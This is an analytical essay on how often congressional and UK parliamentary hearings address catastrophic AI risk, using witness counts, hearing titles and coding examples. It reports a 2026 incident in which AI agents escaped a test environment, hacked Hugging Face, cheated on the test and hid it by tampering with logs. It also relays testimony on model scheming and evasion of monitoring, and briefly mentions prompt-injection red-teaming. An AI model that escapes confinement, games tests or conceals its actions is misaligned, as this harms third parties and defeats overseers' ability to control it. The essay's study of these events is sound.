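The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, and Michael Kratsios testified about it to a Senate subcommittee on September 10. Most of the plan is about innovation, data centers and exports, but short sections cover biosecurity and testing the most advanced models for national security risks. A senator could therefore have asked about engineered pandemics and stayed on topic. Ted Budd, the chair, asked about obstacles to innovation instead. A House hearing later that month was about the future of AI, and Kratsios testified about the plan again in January 2026, this time to a House subcommittee.

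Senators were still worried about AI's harms. On September 16, 2025, Josh Hawley chaired a Judiciary subcommittee hearing at which parents described how chatbots had encouraged their children to harm or kill themselves. Those harms are grave but not catastrophic in the sense used here, so a chart showing only catastrophic risk would make the Senate look much less worried about AI than it was then.

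Two House hearings on December 17, 2025, came closer to catastrophic risk. An Energy and Commerce subcommittee examined AI and biosecurity, and two Homeland Security subcommittees held a joint hearing on the security of AI, quantum computing and cloud services. A month earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model in a spying campaign against about 30 organizations.

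Such talk can easily stay below the threshold for catastrophe, as it did at the cyber hearing. According to Rev's transcript, *Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*, Representative Shri Thanedar opened by saying that hostile nations had used cyberattacks to spy, demand ransoms and "cripple critical infrastructure." He was describing decades of attacks, most of which had nothing to do with AI. The chair, Andy Ogles, worried about America's position as the "sole superpower." In written testimony published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2025), Google described how one of its teams constantly attacks the company's own Gemini model. The team looks for indirect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page, to trick it into revealing private information.

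### The first half of 2026

The Senate Commerce Committee called one of its 2026 sessions "Less Hype, More Help," which suggests a focus on practical uses of AI. In a count by main subject, it would fall under innovation. On April 16 a House Oversight subcommittee discussed AI at a roundtable, and Bernie Sanders held his panel of scientists two weeks later.

A House Homeland Security subcommittee returned to cyber risks on June 4. Pillsbury's *Unpacking the House Homeland Security Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hearing*, a law firm's summary, gave equal weight to how advanced AI helps defenders find and repair software flaws and how it lets attackers find and exploit them on a larger scale. The House Homeland Security Committee's own *AI, Cybersecurity Leaders Stress the Need for US Leadership* (2026) was more optimistic, presenting the session as a call for America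 to lead in developing and deploying the most advanced models.

In one opening statement, the speaker warned of AI agents, software that "plans and acts on its own across our networks," and of coding tools built on foreign models that nobody could fully vet, according to Tech Policy Press' *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*. Less than two months later, Americans were discussing agents that had acted roughly as the speaker described, though these belonged to an American company and had not been sent by a foreign government or criminal.

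### What happened in July 2026

While OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, some of them escaped their confined environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems and had investigated the incident, later told senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, Liu reported. Painter said roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack.

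By these figures, 7 percent of all the agents and more than half of those on the message board took part in the break-in. Painter said the agents had worked out how to cheat on the test and then spent days hiding the cheating, partly by interfering with logs. He described the attack on Hugging Face as "just an offshoot" of that larger effort.

Members of Congress asked for hearings almost at once. *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic on their rogue AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on August 11 that 51 House Democrats had signed letters to OpenAI and Anthropic, after agents from both companies escaped test environments. The letters also called for congressional hearings. Representative Greg Casar led a separate letter with 20 signatures that asked Speaker Mike Johnson to schedule open hearings with the heads of AI companies.

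A congressional aide said the requests disappeared "into the August recess void" (Irwin, 2026, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*). As of September 4, Irwin could find no committee preparing a hearing. The Senate was away until September 14, and the House had just canceled two weeks of work so that members could campaign. Congress also had to pass a budget and deal with a war with Iran. Also on September 4, the public learned that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May and that company officials had known for weeks.

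Sanders announced a private, bipartisan briefing for senators on September 16 with Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, without waiting for a committee to act, according to The Next Web. Cotra had investigated the Hugging Face attack for METR and made one of the most alarming claims about it, writing that it felt "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover.

### "Rogue AI," September 30

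Josh Hawley held the public hearing two weeks later, as chair of a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee that usually handles disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census. Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026) gives the full title as "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks." A search of only the commerce, science and judiciary committees would have missed the hearing. OpenAI said that Altman's invitation arrived only five days beforehand.

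Marius Hobbhahn, whose organization Apollo Research tests models for deception, said researchers already saw "scheming," in which a model knowingly deceives people while pursuing some other goal. He called the recent incidents "our warning shots." He thought leading companies could build fully automated AI researchers within two years. He asked Congress to require "embedded evaluations," which give independent researchers the same access as employees while a model is in development.

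He also wanted companies to preserve the chain of thought, the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer, because people can read it to see what a model is planning. Senator Ruben Gallego asked how far away AI was from communicating in a form that humans could not interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn replied. The year before, researchers had found that one OpenAI model reasoned partly in something other than English, which people could not fully understand. A second model could try to translate, but Hobbhahn called that "a very brittle solution."

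Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster, gave the broadest warning. In his spoken statement, later published in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he said that OpenAI and Anthropic were racing toward superintelligence by automating AI research. He said that AI already wrote almost all the code at such companies, and guessed that it had about a 50 percent chance of doing the whole research process by the end of 2028.

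He then argued that once AI does the research, it will involve groups of agents hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face, and people will be like a board of directors that depends on the agents' own explanations. He said today's models sometimes pursue goals nobody gave them and hide it. In his view, people are also losing the ability to notice, because models can increasingly detect when they are being tested and their written reasoning is getting harder to follow. They are also becoming better than people at hacking, so they could hide what they had done. If a similar incident happened in a year or two, he feared, "we may not notice until it is too late."

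The July incident is strong evidence that agents will pursue goals outside their assignment and conceal it, because Painter described agents doing both. It is weaker evidence that nobody will notice, because investigators eventually pieced together what the agents had done. Kokotajlo had already addressed this objection by telling the senators that there had been several rogue groups, and that OpenAI had let METR investigate only one, with six days on its premises. As he said, his 50 percent forecast is a personal guess, and the rest of the argument does not depend on the date.

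He asked for far more openness about such incidents and for companies to use less of their computing power for AI research. He put the current share at around half for both OpenAI and Anthropic and suggested 10 percent as an example. The companies could use the rest to serve customers and study safety.

Kokotajlo's five-minute statement was the session's clearest warning about losing control of AI, but it does not contain the words "extinction," "existential," "catastrophe" or "loss of control." LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* quotes him on the rising stakes of "misalignment and loss of control," a phrase that must come from his written testimony or his answers to questions.

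Kurt Gaudette of the industrial cybersecurity company Dragos gave a more familiar warning. He said AI was "compressing time and lowering the barrier to entry" for attacks on industrial machinery more than it was inventing new kinds of attack. In Monterrey, Mexico, an AI system had guided an attacker toward the network that runs a water utility's equipment and quickly tried thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the utility had changed the default passwords. A successful attack on one city's water would be a disaster, but not on the national scale that counts as cyber catastrophe.

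Two of the five witnesses (40 percent), Hobbhahn and Kokotajlo, clearly warned of a catastrophe. The count rises to three (60 percent) if a coder includes Painter's testimony about agents that escaped control for days but did no catastrophic damage. The "Rogue AI" hearing therefore scores about the same as the company insiders' hearing of September 2024 and well below the July 2023 hearing. Unlike in earlier hearings, the discussion of loss of control in 2026 started from something that had happened, a change that the share of witnesses doesn't measure.

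### Who should pay

LaCasse reported that Hawley was unsure AI would lead to human extinction but deeply concerned about attacks by AI agents. Hawley gave the examples of an agent crashing a hospital's emergency room or shutting down a bank "so that folks can't get their money." He argued that the people who recklessly made such a product should be responsible. His doubt about extinction is hard to code because he neither asserted the risk nor dismissed it.

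Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, had announced plans for an AI Agent Accountability Act. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), the bill would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, and criminal penalties for hacking would apply to both. Hawley summed up his view as "if you break it, you pay for it," but under the bill, a company that took sensible precautions and still lost control of an agent might not have to pay for the damage, because it hadn't been reckless.

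Paul Ohm, the law professor on the panel, proposed a rule closer to Hawley's slogan. He wanted companies to be strictly liable when their AI agents cause death, serious injury or damage to critical infrastructure, meaning they would pay for the harm however careful they had been. He thought state laws on negligence and defective products, and federal and state bans on unfair or deceptive business practices, already covered some cases. But he expected years of confusing rulings if Congress left the matter to the courts.

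Such incidents are hard to prosecute because intent is hard to prove. Ohm told the senators that the reports on the incident would read "like a criminal indictment" if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee." But nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack anyone, and under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, prosecutors must show that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized. Leonard Bailey, who used to lead the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, said in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) that he would not use that law to bring a charge. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who specializes in AI, answered that only the first company to have such an incident could claim ignorance.

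This part of the hearing was about a real danger from AI, but mostly about harms that someone could later pay for. No company could compensate the victims of a pandemic, so the threat of a lawsuit adds little deterrence once the possible damage exceeds the company's assets. Supporters of liability can reasonably reply that it would push companies to fix weaknesses that cause small failures and might also cause a large one. Kokotajlo's proposals, by contrast, would apply before any harm occurred. A coder should therefore code passages on liability separately from those on loss of control, even though both concern the same 700 agents.

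Senator Richard Blumenthal, now in the minority, connected the two. He promoted another Hawley bill he had co-sponsored, which would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI for risks including loss of control. Hawley also told AI companies they would get no antitrust exemption. An exemption might let competitors agree to slow down together, but Hawley saw that as collusion.

### The split over China

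Most of the subcommittee's other Republicans stayed closer to the White House's position. Rick Scott of Florida repeated that the Chinese Communist Party "wants to destroy our way of life" and said America had to remain competitive. Joni Ernst of Iowa acknowledged fears about AI but said, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." Ashley Moody, also of Florida, asked about fraud, harm to children and how companies should report incidents.

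The division only roughly followed party lines. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, said policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place," because slowing down could put the United States at a disadvantage if China did not. Other Democrats wanted mandatory standards and safety reviews. Andy Kim, the ranking member, had asked about chip customers at the Commerce hearing sixteen months earlier. He now said voluntary promises were not enough and worried that companies might never report many incidents.

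Gallego challenged the assumption behind the race. He asked why a country that had "severely restricted the internet and social media" would let rogue AI agents "go crazy" in its tightly controlled economy. That record is a good reason to doubt that China would tolerate agents like the ones that attacked Hugging Face. It is weaker evidence that China would slow its research, since a government can control what the public uses and still push its laboratories to work faster. Kokotajlo suggested that slower progress in America would also slow China, presumably because Chinese developers learn from American models.

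This exchange belongs under two codes, unlike much of the talk about China in earlier hearings. At the 2025 Commerce hearing, senators treated the race with China as a reason to build faster and hardly mentioned what could go wrong. By September 2026, supporters of the race needed to argue against warnings of catastrophe, as Peters and Ernst did when they cited the race in response to a warning about loss of control.

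### October to December 2026

The hearings that followed were mostly about narrower subjects. By November 24, the House Oversight Committee had set up a page, *Defend, Detect, Disclose* (2026), for a session on cyberattacks that use AI. On December 1, a House Science subcommittee chose the title "Innovation at Work: How Artificial Intelligence Is Improving American Lives and Advancing Discovery," according to the House Science Committee's *Research and Technology Subcommittee Hearing* (2026). Jensen Huang's testimony to the Senate Banking Committee that week was about chips and China.

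The House Homeland Security Committee has scheduled another session, *Not If, But When*, for December 10. It is due to cover advanced AI, risks to encryption and the country's readiness for "a major incident." The four witnesses are the chief executive of Dragos, a policy officer from the company Armadin, the head of a coalition that works on the security of industrial systems, and a fellow at the AI Now Institute. Unlike three of the September witnesses, none of them leads an organization that studies loss of control. They will probably say more about power and water systems than about AI that escapes its makers' control.

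The sessions since late 2025 whose announced subjects came closest to catastrophe have a clear pattern.

| Date | Committee (or its subcommittee) | Announced subject | Closest category |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 17, 2025 | House Energy and Commerce | AI and biosecurity | Biological weapons |
| December 17, 2025 | House Homeland Security | AI, quantum and cloud security | Cyber catastrophe |
| June 4, 2026 | House Homeland Security | Advanced models, agents and coding tools | Cyber catastrophe |
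| September 30, 2026 | Senate Homeland Security | Attacks by AI agents | Loss of control; cyber catastrophe |
| On the committee's site by November 24, 2026 | House Oversight | Cyber incidents involving AI | Cyber catastrophe |
| December 10, 2026 (scheduled) | House Homeland Security | Readiness for a major incident | Cyber catastrophe |

Judging by their announced subjects, five of the six hearings are closest to cyber catastrophe and none is about extinction. Congress already has committees, agencies and laws for cyberattacks, so a chair can schedule a hearing on them without first persuading anyone that superintelligence is possible. Most of what people say at a cyber hearing, though, will be about ordinary attacks that don't meet the threshold.

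### Party control, incidents or insiders?

Party control explains part of the fall. Blumenthal, who had chaired the Senate's longest discussions of extinction in 2023 and 2024, lost the power to choose subjects and call witnesses when Republicans took the Senate. Cruz, who gained that power on the Commerce Committee, wanted to discuss deregulation. President Trump and Speaker Johnson also opposed strict rules, mainly because of China. AFP's *US House Speaker warns curbing AI too sharply could leave China ahead* (2026) reported that Johnson made that argument on September 13, weeks after the Hugging Face attack became public.

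The House doesn't fit this explanation well, because Republicans had controlled it since January 2023. One of 16 members clearly raised loss of control at the House Science hearing in June 2023, and three of 14 did so at the China committee's hearing two years later. Two hearings are a small sample, but if anything, House members raised the subject more often while the same party remained in charge. Democrats, too, said little about catastrophe at the Senate Commerce hearing. A Republican chaired the hearing that dealt most directly with loss of control in 2025 and 2026.

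The individual chair seems to matter more than the party. When Hawley summarized the dangers of AI at Altman's first hearing, in May 2023, he left out catastrophe, but three years later he scheduled a hearing on rogue AI. The day before that hearing, Trump and Johnson met AI executives at the White House, where the companies signed safety commitments that Trump called "morally binding." According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation. Hawley held his hearing against the wishes of his party's leaders, so party control cannot explain it.

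The incident is the more likely reason. Altman was publicly discussing the attack by July 29. The hearing came nine weeks later, but the Senate was in recess for much of that time, and Hawley acted 16 days after it returned. The witnesses and senators also kept bringing up what the agents had done. The December 2025 hearing on cyber risks fits this explanation too, since it came a month after Anthropic's disclosure. The biosecurity hearing held the same day fits less well, because no comparable biological attack had preceded it.

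However, an incident does not guarantee a hearing, because only a chair can call one. House Democrats also asked for a hearing about the same attack, but Johnson did not arrange the session with company heads that they wanted.

Warnings from insiders explain the timing least well, because they were available throughout. Saunders and Toner testified in September 2024, and Kokotajlo left OpenAI that year, partly because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. None of this prevented the silence about catastrophic risk in May 2025. Altman's change of tone may have contributed to it, since he was one of the most prominent insiders and had stopped raising the danger. But he could as easily have been following the political mood as shaping it.

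The warnings did increase just before Hawley's hearing. On September 15, PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety without losing race* (2026) described AI researchers resigning over safety and prominent figures in the field calling for stronger government oversight. These resignations and calls came after the attack became public, and some were probably responses to it, so their effect can't be separated from the attack's. They may have influenced what senators heard more than whether the hearing took place. Without Kokotajlo, the September session might have been almost entirely about liability and hacking.

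On timing alone, the change of Senate chairs best fits the decline in 2025, and the July attack best fits the return of loss of control as a topic in 2026. Both conclusions rest on a few well-known sessions, which are better evidence of the subjects committees chose than of the share of all AI testimony that concerned catastrophic risk.

Democrats take control of both chambers on January 3, 2027, which will provide a better test of whether party control affects how often catastrophic risk comes up. They are already planning more work on AI. Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) reported a proposal for a Senate committee on AI, and Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026) reported that Democrats are convinced the speed of AI development demands action. If catastrophic risk comes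 up much more often in early 2027 without another serious incident, the case that party control matters will be stronger.

More AI hearings do not necessarily mean more discussion of catastrophic risk, though. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks the investigations that lawmakers plan and sorts them into ten groups, including chips, data centers, surveillance and ties between the White House and industry. None of the groups is specifically about safety, although some of the plans under "AI companies and policy" may cover it. The top entry in late November was a promise by the incoming speaker, Hakeem Jeffries, to investigate "business malfeasance" at Nvidia.

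Democrats could also discuss extinction risk in private meetings, which a count of public hearings would miss. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) argue in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that Chuck Schumer made a consequential mistake in 2023 by doing much of the Senate's AI work in private. They objected to his plans at the time and want the new majority to hold open hearings. If Senate leaders return to closed forums, senators could spend more time on extinction in 2027 than in any earlier year while the public transcripts show a decline.

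## How much attention does catastrophe get beside jobs, bias, China and innovation?

Nobody appears to have published a count of public AI hearings by type of risk for either Congress or Parliament. Stanford HAI's *2021 AI Index Report* instead tracked mentions of AI in the congressional record, which more than tripled between the 115th Congress and the 116th. Leach read six Senate hearings closely, but looked for shared beliefs about AI, not how often each danger came up.

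Lack of time used to be a good reason for not reviewing more hearings. Leach's six hearings lasted 15 hours, and at that length the 107 congressional AI hearings in the latest AI Index would take about 270 hours to watch. Language models have made such work much faster. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) used one to sort 19,411 speeches from 33 national parliaments in two days, but it was a study of AI and work and had no category for catastrophe.

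The closest available figures cover witnesses, hearing titles, state reports and speeches. They suggest that committees rarely announce hearings on catastrophe, and announce them far less often than hearings on jobs, China or innovation. They give much less information about how often speakers raise catastrophe at hearings on other subjects.

### Witnesses by subject

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* sorts the witnesses at congressional AI hearings from 2017 to 2025 into 12 subjects. General AI governance had the most, with 113, followed by national security and defense with 74, and together they account for 44 percent of the 425 appearances. The House heard more witnesses than the Senate on most subjects, including national security (49 against 25) and finance and economic policy (36 against 3), but health and biomedical AI had nine in each chamber.

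The House figures allow a rough comparison of the attention given to catastrophe and to competing subjects. The last column is a judgment and is not part of the index.

| AI Index subject | House witnesses | Share of House total | Closest match |
|---|---|---|---|
| General AI governance | 60 | 21% | Could be any |
| National security and defense | 49 | 17% | China; some catastrophic risks |
| Finance and economic policy | 36 | 13% | Innovation; some jobs |
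| R&D and innovation | 30 | 11% | Innovation |
| Government modernization | 29 | 10% | Innovation |
| User risks, rights, and protections | 20 | 7% | Bias |
| Privacy and legal | 18 | 6% | Bias, in part |
| Education and workforce | 15 | 5% | Jobs |
| Health and biomedical AI | 9 | 3% | Innovation; perhaps biological weapons |
| Industry, transportation and energy | 17 | 6% | Innovation |

On these figures, the House heard twice as many witnesses on research and innovation as on education and the workforce. The table has no row for catastrophe because the index has no such category. Warnings about it are spread across several categories that also include much other testimony. The July 2023 Senate hearing, where all three witnesses spoke of catastrophe, was about principles for regulation and probably belongs under general governance. The September 2023 hearing on advanced threats fits best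 under national security. The December 2025 House hearing on AI and biosecurity could fall under either security or health.

The House figures add up to 283, which leaves 142 witnesses for the Senate. Of those, 53 (37 percent) testified on general governance, compared with 21 percent in the House. The Senate Judiciary series with the longest discussions of extinction was broad enough to fit in this category, so much of the testimony about catastrophe may be in the category that gives the least information about what witnesses said.

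The index combines all nine years, so it cannot show whether any subject became more or less common after 2023. The years 2023 and 2025 account for 233 of the 425 appearances (55 percent), but the totals would look the same if security had replaced general governance as the main subject between those two years.

### Subjects in hearing titles

Hearing titles provide more recent evidence. The spring 2026 version of the online tracker *Hearings* had 40 entries, dated from March 25, 2025 to May 21, 2026. Of these, 25 are hearings whose titles give AI or an AI company as the subject. The other 15 match only on a committee's name or concern particular bills.

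| Announced subject | Hearings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Work, skills and education | 6 | 24% |
| China or the AI race | 5 | 20% |
| General policy or the benefits of AI | 5 | 20% |
| Energy | 2 | 8% |
| Chatbots | 2 | 8% |
| Health care | 2 | 8% |
| Finance | 1 | 4% |
| Copyright | 1 | 4% |
| Biosecurity | 1 | 4% |

Only the biosecurity hearing clearly falls within one of the four categories of catastrophe. No title mentions extinction, loss of control or bias.

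Work ranks first because of a single committee. All six hearings belong to "Building an AI-Ready America," a series the House Education and Workforce Committee and its subcommittees held between January and April 2026. None of the 12 hearings from 2025 was mainly about work. One hearing in the series was titled "Safer Workplaces Through Smarter Technology," and others were about training, teaching and adopting AI. Unemployment was not the main subject of the series, and several of the hearings counted under jobs could as easily count under innovation.

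The tracker also misses many hearings. The law firm Freshfields (2025) counted six significant AI hearings in April 2025, a month for which the tracker lists only a business meeting. *AI Hearings* (2025), by the law firm Akin Gump, describes four in the week of September 22, 2025, and the tracker lists none of them. The tracker also omits three House hearings between April and June 2025 at which an R Street Institute analyst testified, the China committee's June 2025 hearing, and the House Homeland Security session on AI and cloud security in December 2025. Even if one of the R Street hearings is among the six that Freshfields counted, at least 14 hearings are missing, so the tracker has at most 25 of 39, or 64 percent.

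Adding only the six missing hearings whose subjects are clear moves general policy into first place with eight hearings, followed by China with seven and work with six. Three of the six were about general policy, covering AI regulation, the federal government's own use of AI, and whether federal law should override state AI rules. Two were about China, the June session and an April one on the Chinese company DeepSeek. The sixth was the December session on cyber risks. The hearings closest to catastrophe rise from one in 25 to two in 31, or 6 percent.

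Catastrophe's small share is probably the most reliable result of the tally. A few missing hearings could change the order of the leading subjects, but they would have to be very different from the listed ones to bring catastrophe near the top. The tally covers only titles, though. Freshfields found that members at the April 2025 hearings worried about "the potential for bias or misuse of AI tools," although bias appears in none of the titles on the tracker.

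Catastrophe can come up in the same way. The House roundtable of April 16, 2026 was about AI's potential, but according to an article republished by Rep. Min's office, it "took a turn toward the existential." Members also brought up government data in chatbots, pornographic images of real people, and military AI that might refuse to carry out a lethal order. Although this was a roundtable, members of a subcommittee could have said the same things at a hearing, and the hearing's title would not have shown it.

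The tracker's list also ends before the alarm of late 2026. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported on September 11 that Anthropic insiders had warned that week that AI could end humanity. The Senate held its "Rogue AI" hearing less than three weeks later. Adding only that hearing to the list would overstate the change, because a fair update would also include every hearing on jobs, energy and health care since May.

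### What state committees wrote

The closest thing to a count by type of risk is a study of state AI committees by Migineishvili and colleagues. They looked for committees set up by state legislatures or governors, trying up to 64 search queries for each state and checking the top ten results. They found committees in 31 states, 18 of which had published a report. They then sorted every risk in those reports into the 24 categories of the AI Risk Repository, a database of more than 700 risks from 65 documents, mostly research papers.

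This let them compare how many state reports and how many research documents mentioned each risk. The categories below are the closest to the subjects in AI hearings.

| Risk | State reports | Research documents |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 11 of 18 (61%) | 63% |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 8 of 18 (44%) | 41% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 3 of 18 (17%) | 57% |
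| AI with dangerous capabilities | 2 of 18 (11%) | 25% |
| Competitive dynamics | 1 of 18 (6%) | 19% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 0 of 18 | 48% |

The state reports mentioned discrimination and jobs about as often as the research documents did. But none of the 18 state reports mentioned AI pursuing its own goals, the category closest to loss of control, while 48 percent of the research documents did. Even with so few reports, this difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If each report had a 48 percent chance of mentioning the risk, the probability that none of them would is less than one in 100,000.

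The research documents are a demanding comparison, however. The repository includes them because they classify AI risks, so each is likely to mention many. Migineishvili and colleagues acknowledge this imbalance. Comparing the state reports only with one another avoids it, and catastrophe still gets less attention than discrimination. Eleven reports discuss discrimination, and three discuss cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm. Even three may overstate the attention to catastrophe, since that category includes cyberattacks far too small to be national disasters. The study's table gives 16 percent for the category, which fits three of 18 reports, but its text gives 13 percent, which fits no whole number of reports.

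Benefits took up more space than risks of any kind. On the study's depth scores, the benefits of AI for government services scored 30 out of 36, while the risks scored 21. For agriculture, the reports described benefits but no risks.

These results may not apply directly to Congress. States do not run the armed forces or control exports, so their committees have less reason to discuss weapons or rivalry with China. Many of the reports also had a practical purpose. Eleven gave economic growth as a motive and ten gave better government operations, while Wisconsin's came from a task force on the workforce. The reports date from 2020 to 2025, before AI agents attacked Hugging Face.

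A committee also chooses what to put in its report, while a hearing transcript includes remarks that most members thought unimportant. A state committee could have heard a witness warn about loss of control and left the warning out. For all these reasons, the state figures probably understate how often catastrophe comes up in congressional hearings. They are better evidence of what legislators and officials think is worth writing down when their main concern is running a state.

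### Jobs in parliamentary speeches

Jobs are the only one of these topics with a good measure of change since 2023, and it comes from debates in full sessions of parliament instead of committee hearings. Chueri and Törnberg collected about 1.5 million speeches from 33 countries, including the UK and the US, mostly from lower houses. They searched for terms related to AI and automation, then used a language model to identify which of the matching speeches connected the technology to work. The share of matching speeches that made this connection rose from 18.0 percent in 2023 to 33.8 percent in the first four months of 2026.

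AI speeches about work and about other subjects both became more common. Overall, AI speeches grew from 1.06 to 1.70 percent of all speeches. These figures imply that AI speeches about work roughly tripled, from 0.19 to 0.57 percent of all speeches, while the rest grew from 0.87 to 1.13 percent. Talk of catastrophe could therefore have increased or fallen, and the study cannot show which. It also cannot show what happened in Congress or Parliament alone, because its figures combine all 33 countries.

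The result also depends on a broad definition of work. Of the 5,317 speeches in the category, 3,076 connected AI directly to matters such as employment, wages or skills. The rest made a less direct connection, for example through productivity. Counting only the direct connections lowers the category's share of AI speeches over the whole period from 27 percent to 16 percent.

Much of the talk about jobs was also about innovation. Of the responses speakers proposed to AI's effects on work, 55 percent were to support adoption and investment, and only 2 percent were to compensate workers.

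The model and the lead human coder agreed closely on which speeches concerned AI and work, with a kappa of 0.95. On speeches chosen to be difficult, the model's kappa with a second coder was 0.68. A similar method would probably work for catastrophe in hearings, but overlaps between subjects would be at least as hard to handle.

### When one passage belongs in several categories

Discussion of catastrophe overlaps most with discussion of China. In written testimony for the June 2025 hearing, Beall (2025) called the AI race with China "the existential challenge in front of us," but added that the race toward superintelligence "gets less attention" than the commercial one because it has no precedent and is harder to grasp. A coder who filed the whole statement under China would understate the attention paid to superintelligence.

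Members also discussed catastrophe and China together. In the transcript from the U.S. House of Representatives (2025), Raja Krishnamoorthi's remarks on the film about rogue AI come between two remarks on China, all within about 15 short lines. Peter Wildeford divided the same hearing into three challenges: commercial competition, losing control of superintelligence, and mass unemployment. Mowshowitz accepted the division but pointed out that the full discussion of people becoming unemployable came only at the end. A list of themes can therefore hide large differences in how much time each one got.

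Loss of control can also come up alongside jobs. In an August 2026 letter asking for hearings with AI executives, Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) first described models that had escaped their tests and hacked other organizations. They warned of "a much larger catastrophe," then turned to AI replacing millions of workers. A hearing on these topics would belong under loss of control, cyber risks and jobs, though its title might mention none of them.

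How such overlaps are treated affects a ranking. Suppose a hearing has ten relevant passages, each with a main subject and some with a second.

| Passages | Main subject | Also mentions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | China | Catastrophe |
| 1 | China | Innovation |
| 2 | Innovation | Nothing else |
| 1 | Innovation | Jobs |
| 1 | Jobs | Catastrophe |
| 1 | Jobs | Bias |
| 1 | Catastrophe | Nothing else |

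If coders record only the main subject, China comes first and catastrophe second to last. If they record every subject, catastrophe comes first.

| Subject | One code per passage | Every code that applies |
|---|---|---|
| China | 4 | 4 |
| Innovation | 3 | 4 |
| Jobs | 2 | 3 |
| Catastrophe | 1 | 5 |
| Bias | 0 | 1 |

Both counts are correct. The first shows that speakers were mostly talking about something else when they mentioned catastrophe, and the second shows that they mentioned it in five of the ten passages. Those five mentions are 50 percent of the passages but only 29 percent of the 17 codes. A researcher who compared the share of passages in one year with the share of codes in a later year would find a large fall in attention even if nothing had changed.

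Recording the main subject and all the others would answer both questions. Chueri and Törnberg did something similar when they gave each speech up to two labels for how the speaker described AI's effect on work and up to two for the proposed response. Two labels would be too few for some opening statements. In Zoe Lofgren's June 2023 statement, which Hendrix published, existential risk came last, after AI's "untold benefits" and five other risks, so a coder limited to two labels would probably leave it out. A count by title would record only innovation for this hearing, because the official record, the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Artificial Intelligence*, gives its full title as "Artificial Intelligence: Advancing Innovation in the National Interest."

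## What do UK committees and debates say about catastrophe?

*Exploring parliamentary AI debates with computational text analysis*, a University of Helsinki study by Ajda Pretnar Žagar, found that members of the UK Parliament who brought up AI between 2015 and 2022 were mostly talking about health care, data protection, Brexit or industry. Catastrophe was not among the leading subjects. By early 2026, peers (members of the House of Lords) were debating whether to seek an international halt to superintelligence.

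### Four subjects before 2023

Pretnar Žagar collected all 1,025 speeches up to July 2022 that contained "AI" or "artificial intelligence." More than 250 came from 2018, when Parliament debated a Lords committee's report on AI. Many speakers mentioned AI only in passing, so Pretnar Žagar kept only the sentences that contained one of the two terms. Software then converted each sentence into a set of numbers, with similar numbers for sentences about similar things, and plotted the sentences on a map. A second program divided the map into groups and picked out the top three keywords in each.

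The sentences did not separate into clear groups, so Pretnar Žagar set the number at four. With only four groups, the program will put sentences about a rare subject into a group about a common one. The result is good evidence that catastrophe was not a leading subject before 2023, but it cannot show that nobody raised it.

An update covered 501 speeches from December 2022 to April 2024 and found a new group of sentences about AI's risks, most of them recent. Pretnar Žagar linked the change to the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. But part of the change may come from the sampling. The first set included any speech that mentioned AI, while the second included only debates with AI in their titles, where speakers have more time to discuss risks. The "risks" may also include fraud and bias. Both sets come from debates, so neither covers what witnesses told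 select committees.

### The Lords inquiry into large language models

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee made the most careful early attempt to say how likely a catastrophe was. It heard 41 expert witnesses on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and looked three years ahead. The committee distinguished catastrophic risk from existential risk in its report, *Large language models and generative AI* (February 2024).

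| | Catastrophic risk | Existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | More than 1,000 deaths, 2,000 casualties or £10 billion in damage | A global threat to human life |
| Within three years | Not likely, but possible | Almost certain not to happen |
| Within ten years | No estimate | Highly likely not to happen |

The committee took the catastrophic level from the government's National Risk Register, which rates all kinds of emergencies. The committee's chapter on risk joins deaths and financial damage with "and/or," so an attack that cost £10 billion and killed nobody would qualify. That is a low bar for a count of talk about mass death. But the summary joins them with "and," which would require both.

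It described three plausible routes to catastrophe. Someone could use a model to help make and release a biological or chemical agent, though they would still need expertise, materials and probably sophisticated facilities. More advanced models could carry out destructive cyberattacks with little human direction. A model built into the water, gas or electricity supply could also fail suddenly, and engineers might struggle to repair it because nobody fully understands how such models reach their answers.

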